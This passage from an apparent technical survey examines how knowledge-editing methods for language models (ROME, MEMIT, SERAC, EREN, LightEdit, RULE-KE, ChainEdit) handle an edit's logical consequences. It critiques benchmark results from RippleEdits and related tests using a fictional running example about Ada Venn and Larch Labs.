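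The paper treats one such case in two ways. In its illustration of relation specificity, the musician Prince gains a sibling and his mother should stay the same. But one of its rules for "sibling" derives a person's mother from their sibling's mother. Suppose Ada's mother is Ruth Venn and Tom's is Inger Berg. After Edit 4, Ruth is still Ada's mother if we follow the illustration, but Inger is her mother if we apply the rule. Ada and Tom might share only a father, or one of the records about their mothers might be wrong. As with Ada's job, the edit doesn't determine which background fact should be given up.

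### Results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested three editors that change weights: ROME, MEMIT (an extension of ROME to many facts at once) and MEND (a trained network that produces the weight changes). They compared these with in-context editing, which instead puts the edit at the start of the prompt, after "Imagine that". The models ranged from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

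For each model and editor, the evaluation included only edits that had succeeded on the edited fact itself and queries that the model had answered correctly before the edit. For GPT-2 XL, this left 29% of the queries in RECENT and 71% in POPULAR. The filter prevents a model from failing just because it never knew the background facts, but it also means different models answered different queries.

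The weight editors' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. In-context editing did better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Alias scores were at least 86.8% in every setting. These scores may not carry over to a pen name like Mira Holt, because some Wikidata aliases closely resemble the original name, as in the paper's example of Prince Roger Nelson for Prince.

Logical generalization was much harder. On POPULAR edits to LLaMA, ROME scored 22.0% and in-context editing 57.2%. GPT-3 scored 31.0% with in-context editing, although it is far larger. On a sample of 100 of these queries, GPT-3 gave non-answers such as "unknown" 49% of the time, and LLaMA did so 28% of the time. On POPULAR, GPT-3 also scored lower on composition through the subject (65.6%) than on composition through the object (86.1%).

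The in-context baseline always receives the right edit in its prompt, so it tests only the answer step, and none of these results measures how well a gate selects edits. A memory-based editor with the same model and prompt would probably score lower on the four criteria where answers should change if its gate were faulty.

The relation-specificity scores show what happens when a gate fires unnecessarily. Because of the filter, the unedited model would score 100% on these queries. With the unneeded edit in its prompt, GPT-3 still scored 100% on RANDOM, but only 83.8% on POPULAR and 73.1% on RECENT.

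Logical generalization was especially poor for edits to popular entities. ROME's score with GPT-J was 53.8% on RANDOM edits and 5.5% on POPULAR ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such gaps could arise because edits to popular entities are more severe. The filter may also contribute. It kept an average of 34% of GPT-J's queries in RANDOM and 76% in POPULAR, so the remaining queries may differ in more than popularity.

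### Newer editors and a score of zero

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) presents a weight editor that limits its changes to directions relevant to the edited fact. The paper compares it with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to those that don't affect a sample of other facts. All three made 100 edits from POPULAR, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of queries answered correctly.

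| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Composition through the object | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Composition through the subject | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Models edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT answered every alias query correctly but missed at least half of the compositions and about three quarters of the logical generalizations. SUIT was slightly better than AlphaEdit at propagating edits but worse at preserving other facts about the subject.

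The zeros for composition through the subject are strong evidence of failure only if they came from many queries. The benchmark averages 3.9 such queries per edit, so 100 edits have about 390 before filtering. Zero correct out of 390 independent queries would put the true success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But the standard filter removes every query that the model couldn't answer before the edit, and models often fail two-step questions. If only ten queries remained, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

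Park and colleagues don't report how many queries the zeros are based on or which model they used for this test. In 2023, MEMIT with GPT-2 XL scored 21.2% on the same criterion and subset, so the zeros don't show that weight editing can't produce this kind of ripple effect. MEMIT also scored 100% on aliases in that earlier test, compared with 13.1% in Park and colleagues' test, which suggests that the setup matters a great deal. The perfect preservation scores are weak evidence because 100 edits have only about 50 preservation queries before filtering.

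Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, include some of an edit's consequences in the edit itself. Their method builds a neighborhood of related facts around each edit, including some that should change with it and others that should stay the same. If the US president changes, for example, the first lady should change as well, but not the capital. The method uses logical rules to derive the facts that should change, following an earlier editor called ChainEdit.

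Joint neighborhood optimization (JNO) then plans the changes to all these facts together before it alters any weights. A layer looks up each fact using an internal vector called a key. One penalty keeps the planned outputs similar for facts that are being changed and whose keys lie close together. Another discourages large changes to facts whose keys point in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to be preserved. If the plan fails to produce the intended answers, JNO skips the edit.

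Huang and colleagues tested it on 839 POPULAR edits, applied one after another in batches of ten. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model are again percentages.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 58.3 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| Both kinds of composition | 38.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
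| Relation specificity | 43.5 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 37.6 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 |

JNO scores highest on every criterion, including those where facts should stay the same. Removing the penalty that keeps related outputs similar lowered the scores for logical generalization, composition and aliasing by about 11 points each. Removing the penalty that protects other facts lowered relation specificity by 16 points and preservation by 19.

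These scores aren't comparable with those that Park and colleagues report. AlphaEdit's logical generalization rose from 21.0% to 60.5%, but here every editor also received the derived facts from the neighborhood as edits. Huang and colleagues used no benchmark queries or answers to build the neighborhoods, but a fact derived by a rule can still be one that the benchmark tests. AlphaEdit's alias score fell from 100% to 62.6%, possibly because many edits accumulated in the same weights.

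A pooled score for the two kinds of composition also hides how well an editor handles the harder kind. The benchmark averages 6.1 object queries and 3.9 subject queries per edit, so an editor that answered every object query and no subject query would score 61%. JNO could therefore have scored its 58.2% without answering any queries like the one about Larch Labs' founder.

Huang and colleagues' preliminary analysis bears more directly on closeness as a definition of scope. They used five editors to apply only the requested edits to GPT-J, then queried the facts in each edit's neighborhood. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed had the right new answer, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Damage to facts that should have stayed the same increased as their keys got closer to the edit's key, whereas propagation to related facts was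 highest at moderate closeness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, but the results suggest that closeness helps an edit spread both to its consequences and to facts that are merely nearby.

### Rules mined from a database

Writing $D_r$ by hand limits a benchmark to a small set of relations. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, try to remove this limit by mining the rules automatically. They took 1,000 questions from each of two editing benchmarks, MLaKE and MQuAKE, identified the entities in them, and retrieved facts about those entities from DBpedia, a public database similar to Wikidata. The program AMIE3 found recurring patterns in these facts and turned them into rules. A language model used the rules and facts to write multi-step questions. Removing questions without usable entities left 831 source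 questions from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE.

In their main example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian. A mined rule then changes her husband's nationality too:

$$\text{spouse}(X, Y) \land \text{citizenship}(X, Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y, Z).$$

Many couples share a nationality, but marriage doesn't guarantee it. Rule mining finds statistical regularities like this one along with rules that hold by definition, such as the symmetry of "sibling". A benchmark that treats both as certain will penalize an editor that sensibly leaves the husband's nationality unchanged.

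Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested three methods that edit weights on versions of GPT-2: ROME, constrained fine-tuning and Knowledge Neurons, which changes the neurons it identifies with a fact. The F1 scores below are for the MLaKE questions and measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Editor and model | Edited facts | Rule-based questions |
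|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

The scores on the edited facts are so low that many of the edits probably failed, so the largest gap, 24 points for fine-tuning, is only weak support for their conclusion that editors insert facts without the consequences. On MQuAKE, fine-tuning had an exact-match score of zero for every model on both the rule-based questions and the edited facts. The zeros on the rule-based questions can't be evidence of missing consequences, because the edits themselves weren't in place.

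The Knowledge Neurons result is surprising because consequences should be harder than the edit itself. It may be explained by the published algorithm, which gives the language model that writes each question the rules and the DBpedia facts but not the edit. The expected answer can therefore be an old fact that the edit never affected. For example, one sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, but its attached rule concerns shared thumbnail images. An editor that barely changes the model would score poorly on the edited facts and comparatively well on questions like this. The benchmark shows that automatic rule mining is feasible, but its scores don't reliably measure whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it.

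### What the criteria leave out

The two-hop limit excludes longer chains. "In which country does the founder of Larch Labs live?" needs three facts: who founded the company, where she lives and which country that city is in. Edit 1 changes the answer, but neither composition criterion includes the query. The criteria also don't combine with each other, so the alias tests include Mira Holt's city but not her country, although the Datalog rules derive both.

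Cohen and colleagues test one edit at a time and leave joint edits to future work. They therefore have no query like the Fir Labs founder question, whose answer changes only when Edits 1 and 3 both hold. The sequential tests in later papers apply many edits but still derive each query from a single one, so they don't cover this case either.

The test queries also don't cover deletions. $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ includes facts the model should delete, but every query has an expected object. If an edit removes the only support for an answer, the right response may be "unknown", but answering this way earns no credit under any criterion. The small models in the *DeltaLogic* tests were weak at this kind of change.

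A dependency missing from $D_r$ can make the benchmark penalize a correct answer. Suppose people vote where they live, the database records that Ada votes in Oslo, and an edit changes her home to Lisbon. If "votes in" is among the 54 relations but not in the set for "lives in", the program treats it as independent and generates a relation-specificity query with the answer "Oslo". An editor that correctly answers "Lisbon" is then marked wrong.

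Gaps in Wikidata mostly cause missing tests. If nobody has entered Mira Holt as an alias, there is no alias query, and if the entry for Larch Labs has no founder, there is no founder query. Outdated entries are worse, because they produce tests with wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a language model's own knowledge where a database is incomplete, though this would introduce the model's errors into the tests.

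The benchmark also has few of the near misses that are hard for a gate to classify. It omits paraphrases and questions about similar subjects, which other benchmarks such as CounterFact cover, so it has no counterpart to the Ada Penn query. Its out-of-scope queries for Edit 1 would all be about Ada herself, and a gate that also fired on every question about Tom's home would lose no points.

The benchmark also has no queries about distant facts, such as the population of Poland, which shouldn't change when an edit changes the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues explain that there are too many such facts to consider, and that it is unclear how a program could determine which of them an edit should affect. Sampling distant facts at random would catch widespread damage, but labeling each one as unaffected requires the definition of scope that the benchmark was meant to approximate.

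## Gates that judge each stored edit against the query

An editor that stores its edits as text can use a trained classifier or a language model to compare the query with one edit at a time and judge whether that edit applies. The model can learn which differences in wording matter, and it can use facts from its own training, for example that Lisbon is in Portugal. But its decision can depend only on the two texts and its weights, which don't contain enough information for some of the queries about Ada.

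### SERAC's classifier

Singh calls every gate a "scope classifier", after the one in SERAC, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. SERAC's classifier $g$ scores each stored edit $z$ against the query $x$, and the gate applies the top-scoring edit if its score is at least 0.5.

In training, each edit comes with an in-scope query and an out-of-scope query from the samplers $I$ and $O$. The classifier should give the first pair a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, so training minimizes the average of

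$$-\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) - \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

If the classifier gives 0.9 to the paraphrase of Ada's question and 0.2 to the question about Tom, the loss is 0.33. If it gives Tom's question 0.8 instead, the loss rises to 1.71. The edit's text includes the new answer, so the classifier could in principle treat a move to Lisbon differently from a move to Bergen.

Mitchell and colleagues compared two designs for $g$. The one that needs less computation turns the edit and the query into separate vectors and gives them a score of $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the vectors. The score is at least 0.5 when $d$ is at most about 0.83. This design is therefore a distance gate with the same threshold for every edit, although training determines where the vectors lie.

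The other design, cross-attention, feeds both texts to the network together, so it can compare them word by word before producing a score. This helps when small differences matter, such as between a sentence about 105,000 coronavirus deaths and one about 111,000. A single vector may not reliably distinguish the two sentences, but cross-attention can compare the numbers directly.

The experiments date from 2022 and used small models. The edited model was T5-large (770 million parameters) for QA-hard, the harder of two question-answering tests, and the even smaller BERT-base for the fact-checking test. The table gives results with ten stored edits and distilBERT, a compact language model, as the classifier. Edit success is the share of in-scope queries with the right new answer. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope queries whose answers change, so it equals one minus locality.

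| Test | Classifier | Edit success | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-hard | Separate embeddings | 0.921 | 0.029 |
| QA-hard | Cross-attention | 0.983 | 0.009 |
| Fact-checking | Separate embeddings | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Fact-checking | Cross-attention | 0.831 | 0.074 |

Cross-attention improved every score. Replacing distilBERT with the larger BERT-base made much less difference. On QA-hard, edit success with cross-attention stayed at 0.983.

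Mitchell and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy separately from the answers.

| Queries | QA-hard | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 0.985 | 0.909 (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 0.855 | |
| Out of scope, easy | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Out of scope, hard | 0.967 | 0.706 |

On the hard in-scope queries in QA-hard, SERAC's answer network was right 98.7% of the time, so most failures there came from the gate. The answer step also matters. When the unedited T5-large received the edits selected by the same gate, edit success was only 0.278, compared with 0.913 for SERAC.

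Some of the apparent errors on hard out-of-scope claims may be due to wrong labels. In the only such pair printed in the paper, the edit states that only 7 of the 16 AFC football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The claim labelled out of scope is that fewer than half of them did so between 1995 and 2017. But this follows from the edit, because a shorter period can't include more teams. A classifier that judged the claim to be in scope would be correct but marked wrong.

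### What "entailed" meant in these tests

Mitchell and colleagues describe the hard in-scope queries in QA-hard as logically entailed. Programs generated two kinds, reversed questions and true-or-false questions. For Edit 1, these would be "Who lives in Lisbon?" and "True or false: Ada lives in Oslo". The first can be answered from the edit alone. The second also requires the assumption that a person has one home city, but neither requires another fact triple.

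The country and founder queries do need one, so QA-hard contains no queries like them. The accuracy of 0.855 on QA-hard measures how well the gate recognized some of the shortest possible inferences.

*UniEdit* is a broader test whose in-scope queries include multi-step questions, reversed relations and aliases. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, SERAC scored 83.7 on these queries and 84.3 on locality. The unedited model scored 51.8 on the in-scope queries, and GRACE scored 51.9. The in-scope score pools all kinds of query, and most editors did worse on queries that combined several kinds. SERAC's in-scope score dropped considerably when its training data came from a single field, such as chemistry, so the classifier seems to depend on training on similar edits.

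### EREN and the "unanswerable" option

Chen and colleagues' editor, EREN, stores each edit as a sentence in a notebook. When a query arrives, an off-the-shelf retriever selects the five notes whose embeddings best match it. The language model then reads the notes and the question, with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the notes don't settle it, so EREN needs no separately trained classifier. If the model gives that reply, EREN asks again without the notes.

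Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,024 CounterFact edits with FLAN-T5-XL, a model trained to follow instructions. The out-of-scope questions concerned either a neighboring subject, such as Tom for Edit 1, or an unrelated fact about the edited subject, such as Ada's birthplace. In the table, which gives percentages, "One step" means the model answered with the notes in its prompt and no separate relevance check.

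| Editor | Edit success | Answers preserved, neighboring subject | Answers preserved, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 96.9 | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC, similar questions added as negatives | 93.9 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| One step | 98.4 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 96.9 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

SERAC's classifier apparently learned to accept almost anything that named the edited subject. Harder negatives helped, but EREN did far better without any training on edits. Its explicit relevance check accounts for most of this advantage, since the one-step version preserved few of the answers. Instruction tuning also matters. With a T5 model without it, the harmonic mean of edit success and preservation was about half as high, mostly because preservation was lower.

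The comparison favors EREN in two ways. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on zsRE and tested it on CounterFact without further training. They also filtered the test questions with an inference model, because they had found wrong labels on 12.5% of the in-scope and 36.9% of the out-of-scope questions in a sample. The filter removed in-scope questions that looked unrelated to the edit and out-of-scope questions that looked related to it. This left questions whose relevance a language model can judge easily, which helps EREN because it uses a language model to judge relevance.

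The in-scope questions in this test are all paraphrases. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues turned 512 edits into "Is it true that ...?" questions. EREN answered all of them correctly and SERAC none. But each question repeats its edit, so a model that always said "yes" would also have scored 100%. SERAC's score isn't evidence that its gate failed either, because in the paper's example it answers "Boris Johnson", the object of the edit, so the gate must have fired and the answer network failed.

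### A selector based on natural language inference

Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, treat the gate's decision as natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In their editor, LightEdit, the stored edit is the premise and the query is the hypothesis. A retriever finds five candidate edits, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scores each one together with the query. LightEdit keeps every edit that scores at least 0.5. If it keeps none, the unedited model answers. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the kept edits to the prompt and makes the first token of the old answer less likely.

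Training took one pass over 1,000 examples from zsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits. The table shows the selector's accuracy on individual pairs and the editor's results with Llama 3.1 after 1,000 edits.

| Dataset | Selector accuracy | In-scope queries answered correctly | Out-of-scope answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 100% | 95% | 99.7% |
| CounterFact | 83% | 81% | 97.8% |
| RippleEdits | 96% | 96% | 99.8% |

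Removing the selector reduced the share of preserved answers on zsRE from 99.7% to 46.1%.

The selector is 83% accurate on CounterFact, and most of its errors are probably edits that it wrongly rejected. If it had wrongly accepted 17% of unrelated edits, independently, it would have accepted at least one of the five candidate edits for about 60% of out-of-scope queries. But the editor preserved 97.8% of the answers to those queries. Wrong rejections would also explain why the editor answered only 81% of the paraphrases correctly.

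It is unclear whether the 96% on RippleEdits includes multi-step queries. Jung and colleagues describe their in-scope measure as accuracy on rewordings, but they take their metrics from *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (2024), which pools logical generalization, both kinds of composition and aliasing into one score on RippleEdits. LightEdit has no separate score for any of them.

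The same 2024 paper introduced RECIPE, which replaces the fixed cut-off with a trained dummy edit. A stored edit applies only if it matches the query better than the dummy, so the cut-off varies by query. RECIPE scored 85.5% on the pooled in-scope queries after 1,000 edits to Llama 2, but only 50.5% when Jung and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1. A difference that large makes it hard to tell how much of LightEdit's lead is due to its gate.

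On *UniEdit*, which wasn't part of its training data, LightEdit scored 83.3 on in-scope queries and 92.4 on locality. Jung and colleagues print 85.7 for SERAC's in-scope score, but their SERAC average matches only the original 83.7. LightEdit therefore did about as well as SERAC on in-scope queries and better on locality.

### Questions are not statements

An edit can entail a statement but not a question such as "In which country does Ada live?", because a question is neither true nor false. A gate that uses inference labels for questions therefore needs a rule for turning each question into a statement.

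A gate can combine the question with the model's old answer and test the resulting statement against the edit. The premise in each row below is "Ada Venn lives in Lisbon".

| Query | Statement with the old answer | Correct label | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is Ada Venn's home city?" | Ada lives in Oslo | Contradiction | Yes |
| "In which country does Ada live?" | Ada lives in Norway | Contradiction, given that Lisbon is in Portugal | Yes |
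| "In which city does the founder of Larch Labs live?" | The founder of Larch Labs lives in Oslo | Contradiction, given that Ada is the founder | Yes |
| "In which city does Tom Berg live?" | Tom lives in Oslo | Neutral | No |

Under this rule, contradiction rather than entailment signals that the answer has changed. A selector with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, puts contradictions and neutral statements in the same class. If those labels are taken literally, the selector would reject the true-or-false query about Ada living in Oslo, because her living in Lisbon doesn't entail that she lives in Oslo.

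LightEdit's selector can avoid this mistake because its training labels mark whether an edit is relevant to a query, whatever the logical relation between them. It also starts from a general-purpose version of XLM-RoBERTa not specially trained in inference. "Entailment" here therefore mostly means relevance, and what the selector accepts depends on its 1,000 training examples.

The rule based on old answers has drawbacks too. The model has to answer once before the gate can decide. And if the model never learned where Ada lives, the edit has no old answer to contradict, even though it supplies a new one.

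EREN instead accepts a question if the notes contain its answer. This works for new facts, but it fails for retractions. Suppose a note reads only "Ada no longer lives in Oslo." The note doesn't contain the answer to "In which city does Ada live?", so a model that follows the instruction outputs "unanswerable". EREN then runs the question again without the note, and the model outputs "Oslo".

The country query has a similar problem. "Ada lives in Lisbon" doesn't mention Portugal, so a strict reader would call the question unanswerable, while a generous one would infer the country. The prompt's instruction doesn't specify which reading is right.

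For fact-checking, where the queries are already statements, Chen and colleagues let the model answer "yes", "no" or "it's impossible to say". In principle, this separates contradiction from irrelevance, but they note that FLAN-T5's training examples don't clearly distinguish "no" from "it's impossible to say". EREN still did better than SERAC on this task, with 81.5% edit success against 60.1% and 79.6% preservation against 67.9%.

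### Verdicts that depend on other facts

Neither Edit 1 nor the founder query mentions that Ada founded Larch Labs, so a pairwise judge can match them for the right reason only if its own weights hold that fact. The same applies to the query about Mira Holt.

SERAC and LightEdit use judges much smaller than current language models, so the judge may lack facts that the answering model has. EREN avoids this mismatch by using the same model to judge edits and to answer queries. But no judge will have learned who founded a company that its training data doesn't mention.

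Even a judge that has learned every fact that was true before the edits will make mistakes once an edit changes the link. Edit 2 makes Tom the founder of Larch Labs, and Edit 3 makes Ada the founder of Fir Labs.

| Stored edits | Query | Should the gate accept Edit 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | City of Larch Labs' founder | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | City of Larch Labs' founder | No |
| 1 | City of Fir Labs' founder | No |
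| 1 and 3 | City of Fir Labs' founder | Yes |

A pairwise score depends only on the edit and the query, so it can't change with the rest of the store. Any gate that scores edits this way must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two Larch Labs cases and at least one of the two Fir Labs cases. No amount of training removes this limit, so it is stricter than the failure of the union rule.

Retraining the judge after every edit would add the new founders to its weights, but would give up the main advantage of keeping edits outside the model.

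A judge that compares each edit separately also has trouble with edits that replace each other. Mitchell and colleagues point out that SERAC gives the same result whether edits arrive in sequence or all at once, because it adds them to a list. If Ada moves to Lisbon and later to Madrid, both edits match a question about her home, and the list doesn't mark Madrid as the later one. An editor can solve this by overwriting the old record if it detects that both edits concern the same triple.

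Storing more edits creates more chances for a false match, but in practice performance drops little. SERAC's performance hardly changed with up to 75 edits, and LightEdit's average score fell only from 0.966 to 0.963 between 1,000 and 5,000 edits. If false matches were independent, a judge that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in a thousand would attach an edit to 63% of unrelated queries with 1,000 edits stored. False matches seem instead to be concentrated among queries that closely resemble an edit.

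### Reading several edits at once

After Edits 1 and 3, the correct answer to the Fir Labs query is Lisbon, and finding it requires both edits. SERAC gives the answer network only one. With Edit 3, the network receives the new founder's name but not her new home. With Edit 1, it receives Ada's new home but nothing that connects her with Fir Labs.

LightEdit can keep several edits, but it scores each one separately. If the selector rejects Edit 1 because it judges the edit by the old founder, the language model receives only Edit 3. A more lenient selector would pass on both edits and leave the model to determine which are relevant. But it would also pass on Edit 1 when Tom is still the founder, and rely on the model to ignore it.

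EREN judges its five notes together, so its judgment of one can depend on the others. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 512 multi-step questions from HotpotQA and stored all the accompanying passages as edits. Edit success rose from 38.9% to 70.7% as the model read more notes, most sharply when it went beyond a single note. Over the same range, the share of preserved answers fell from 95.7% to 89.1%, because reading more notes also let more irrelevant ones affect the answers.

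The test is easier than the founder query in one respect, because the notebook held the passages for every step. With Edit 1 alone, the notebook would contain Ada's new home but not the fact that she founded Larch Labs. The model would have to recall that fact from its weights, and the instruction to reply "unanswerable" discourages this.

If it replies "unanswerable", EREN discards all the notes, including those relevant to part of the question. Suppose Tom lives in Bergen, and the notebook contains only Edit 2, which makes him the founder of Larch Labs. Asked where the founder lives, a strict reader replies "unanswerable" because the note doesn't say where Tom lives. The model then answers "Oslo" from memory, as if Ada were still the founder.

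Speed is another reason to limit how much a gate reads. The times below are for single queries on each paper's own hardware, so they show each gate's overhead but not which gate is fastest.

| Gate | Work per query | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC, separate embeddings | Encode the query, find the nearest edit | 92 ms for an out-of-scope query, 87 ms without the editor |
| SERAC, cross-attention | One classifier run per stored edit | 19 ms with ten edits, 7 ms without the editor |
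| LightEdit | Retrieve five edits, one classifier run for each | 202 ms, compared with 185 ms for a fine-tuned model without a gate |
| EREN | Retrieve five notes, then up to two runs of the full language model | None |

Cross-attention over the whole store doesn't scale well. If the 12 milliseconds it adds for ten edits grew in proportion, 1,000 edits would add 1.2 seconds to every query. Retrieving five candidates first keeps the number of comparisons constant, but when an answer depends on two edits, both must be among the five.

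This is rarely a problem for paraphrases. On zsRE, LightEdit did nearly as well with one candidate as with five, and using ten did not improve it further. The Fir Labs query is harder. Suppose the store holds Edit 3 and 200 edits that move people, including Ada, to new cities. Edit 3 should rank near the top because the query mentions Fir Labs. But Ada's move resembles the query no more than the other 199 do, so the retriever has no basis for ranking it higher until something has read Edit 3 and identified her as the founder. Reading all 200 would include her move, but would make the prompt much longer and add many more irrelevant notes. A second search, for Ada's home, would find it directly, but that requires splitting the query into steps.

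## Working out an edit's consequences when it is stored

An editor can avoid the second search by doing the reasoning earlier. When Edit 1 arrives, the editor can infer that the founder of Larch Labs now lives in Lisbon and store that sentence as a separate entry. A later question about the founder's city is then nearly a paraphrase of a stored entry, so even a distance gate can match it. The match doesn't depend on looking up who founded the company, because the editor used that fact when it wrote the entry.

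Working out an edit's consequences when it is stored saves effort overall if queries are much more common than edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the approach for this reason in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, comparing about 252,000 new websites a day with 8.5 billion daily Google searches.

For Edit 1, the editor would store at least these entries:

| Stored entry | Kind | What it rests on besides Edit 1 |
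|---|---|---|
| "Ada Venn lives in Lisbon" | The edit itself | Nothing |
| "Mira Holt lives in Lisbon" | Alias | Mira Holt is Ada's pen name |
| "Ada Venn lives in Portugal" | Composition through the object | Lisbon is in Portugal |
| "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Lisbon" | Composition through the subject | Ada founded Larch Labs |
| "Ada Venn does not live in Oslo" | Relation rule | A person has one home city |
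| "Lisbon's residents include Ada Venn" | Relation rule | "Has resident" is the inverse of "lives in" |
| "Mira Holt lives in Portugal" | Alias and composition | The pen name, and Lisbon is in Portugal |
| "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Portugal" | Both compositions | Ada founded Larch Labs, and Lisbon is in Portugal |

The new entries also create new near misses. The question about the founder of Fir Labs had a word overlap of 0.42 with the prompt of Edit 1, but it has an overlap of 0.82 with the same question about Larch Labs. A loose gate would now answer "Lisbon" for Tom's company too.

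### RULE-KE

Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, derive such entries automatically with a method called RULE-KE, which first runs the rule-mining program AMIE3 on Wikidata. Each rule AMIE3 finds has a chain of relations as its condition, a single relation as its conclusion, and a support score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the rule is to hold.

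When an edit arrives, RULE-KE selects the rules that involve the edited relation. It encodes the edited relation $r$ and every relation $r_k$ in a rule's condition as vectors, and keeps the rule if

$$\alpha \cdot \max_k \mathrm{sim}(r, r_k) > \delta,$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the threshold $\delta$ is 0.8. A rule with support 0.9 and a best similarity of 0.95 scores 0.855 and passes. A rule with support of 0.8 or less never passes, since the similarity can't exceed 1.

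The last step fills in the variables of the selected rule. In the country rule, $z_0$ is the person, $z_1$ the city and $z_2$ the country. Edit 1 sets $z_0$ to Ada and $z_1$ to Lisbon. To find $z_2$, RULE-KE searches for a stored edit about Lisbon's country. If there is none, it queries a language model, which returns "Portugal", and the editor stores that Ada lives in Portugal.

To apply a founder rule, RULE-KE has to work backward from the founder and city in Edit 1 to the company. Because it searches the stored edits first, it can combine two of them. If Edit 3 has already made Ada the founder of Fir Labs, the search finds Fir Labs, and the editor stores that its founder lives in Lisbon. A gate that scores each edit separately can handle this case correctly only by mishandling another.

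But the search returns only one name for each blank. After Edit 3, Ada is the founder of both companies, so an editor that finds only Fir Labs writes no entry for Larch Labs. Cheng and colleagues found that working backward often failed for this reason. Their example is the question "Who holds American nationality?", which has a great many correct answers.

They added the derived entries to the memories of three editors that split questions into steps. For the main test, they built RKE-EVAL, a set of 2,947 multi-step questions based on 17 rules. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly without and with the derived entries.

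| Editor | Edits in batches of 1 | Batches of 100 | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 18.2 → 41.2 | 13.8 → 16.3 | 2.0 → 14.3 |
| PokeMQA | 19.8 → 42.2 | 14.8 → 19.7 | 3.8 → 16.8 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 16.5 → 38.8 | 15.8 → 32.7 | 14.2 → 27.7 |

RKE-EVAL suits the method because its questions come from rules mined in the same database. On the MQuAKE benchmark, TEMPLE-MQA improved from 46.7% to 52.3% with edits in batches of one, but only from 41.3% to 42.2% with all edits together.

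The derived entries made the edit memory about 3.9 times as large. They also slightly lowered accuracy on questions where no edit affected the facts in the rule. Cheng and colleagues think the extra entries made it harder to retrieve the right one. If so, deriving consequences makes some queries easier for the gate and others harder.

### Putting the consequences into the weights

RULE-KE can also pass its derived facts to an editor that changes weights. With MEMIT, accuracy on RKE-EVAL rose from 15.1% to 29.1% when edits were made in batches of one. When all edits were made together, it rose from 0.54% to 0.95%, so the model was still wrong on more than 99% of the questions.

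In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) use derived facts only to change weights. For each relation, they sampled 10,000 entity pairs from Wikidata and looked for other paths of up to three facts that often connect the same pairs. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then rated each rule, written as an English sentence, on a five-level scale, and ChainEdit kept those rated "True" or "Usually True".

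ChainEdit turns each remaining rule into one or more templates for deriving new facts from an edit. For example, if an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, one template derives that Alice's mother is Carol's spouse. ChainEdit queries the language model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and writes both facts (Alice's father is Carol and her mother is Mary) into the weights as one batch.

The table shows percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the popular subset of RippleEdits, without and with ChainEdit.

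| Weight editor | Logical generalization | Both kinds of composition | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 38.0 → 41.9 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5 | 33.2 → 39.5 | 40.1 → 39.6 |
| LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7 | 41.7 → 51.0 | 45.6 → 48.2 |

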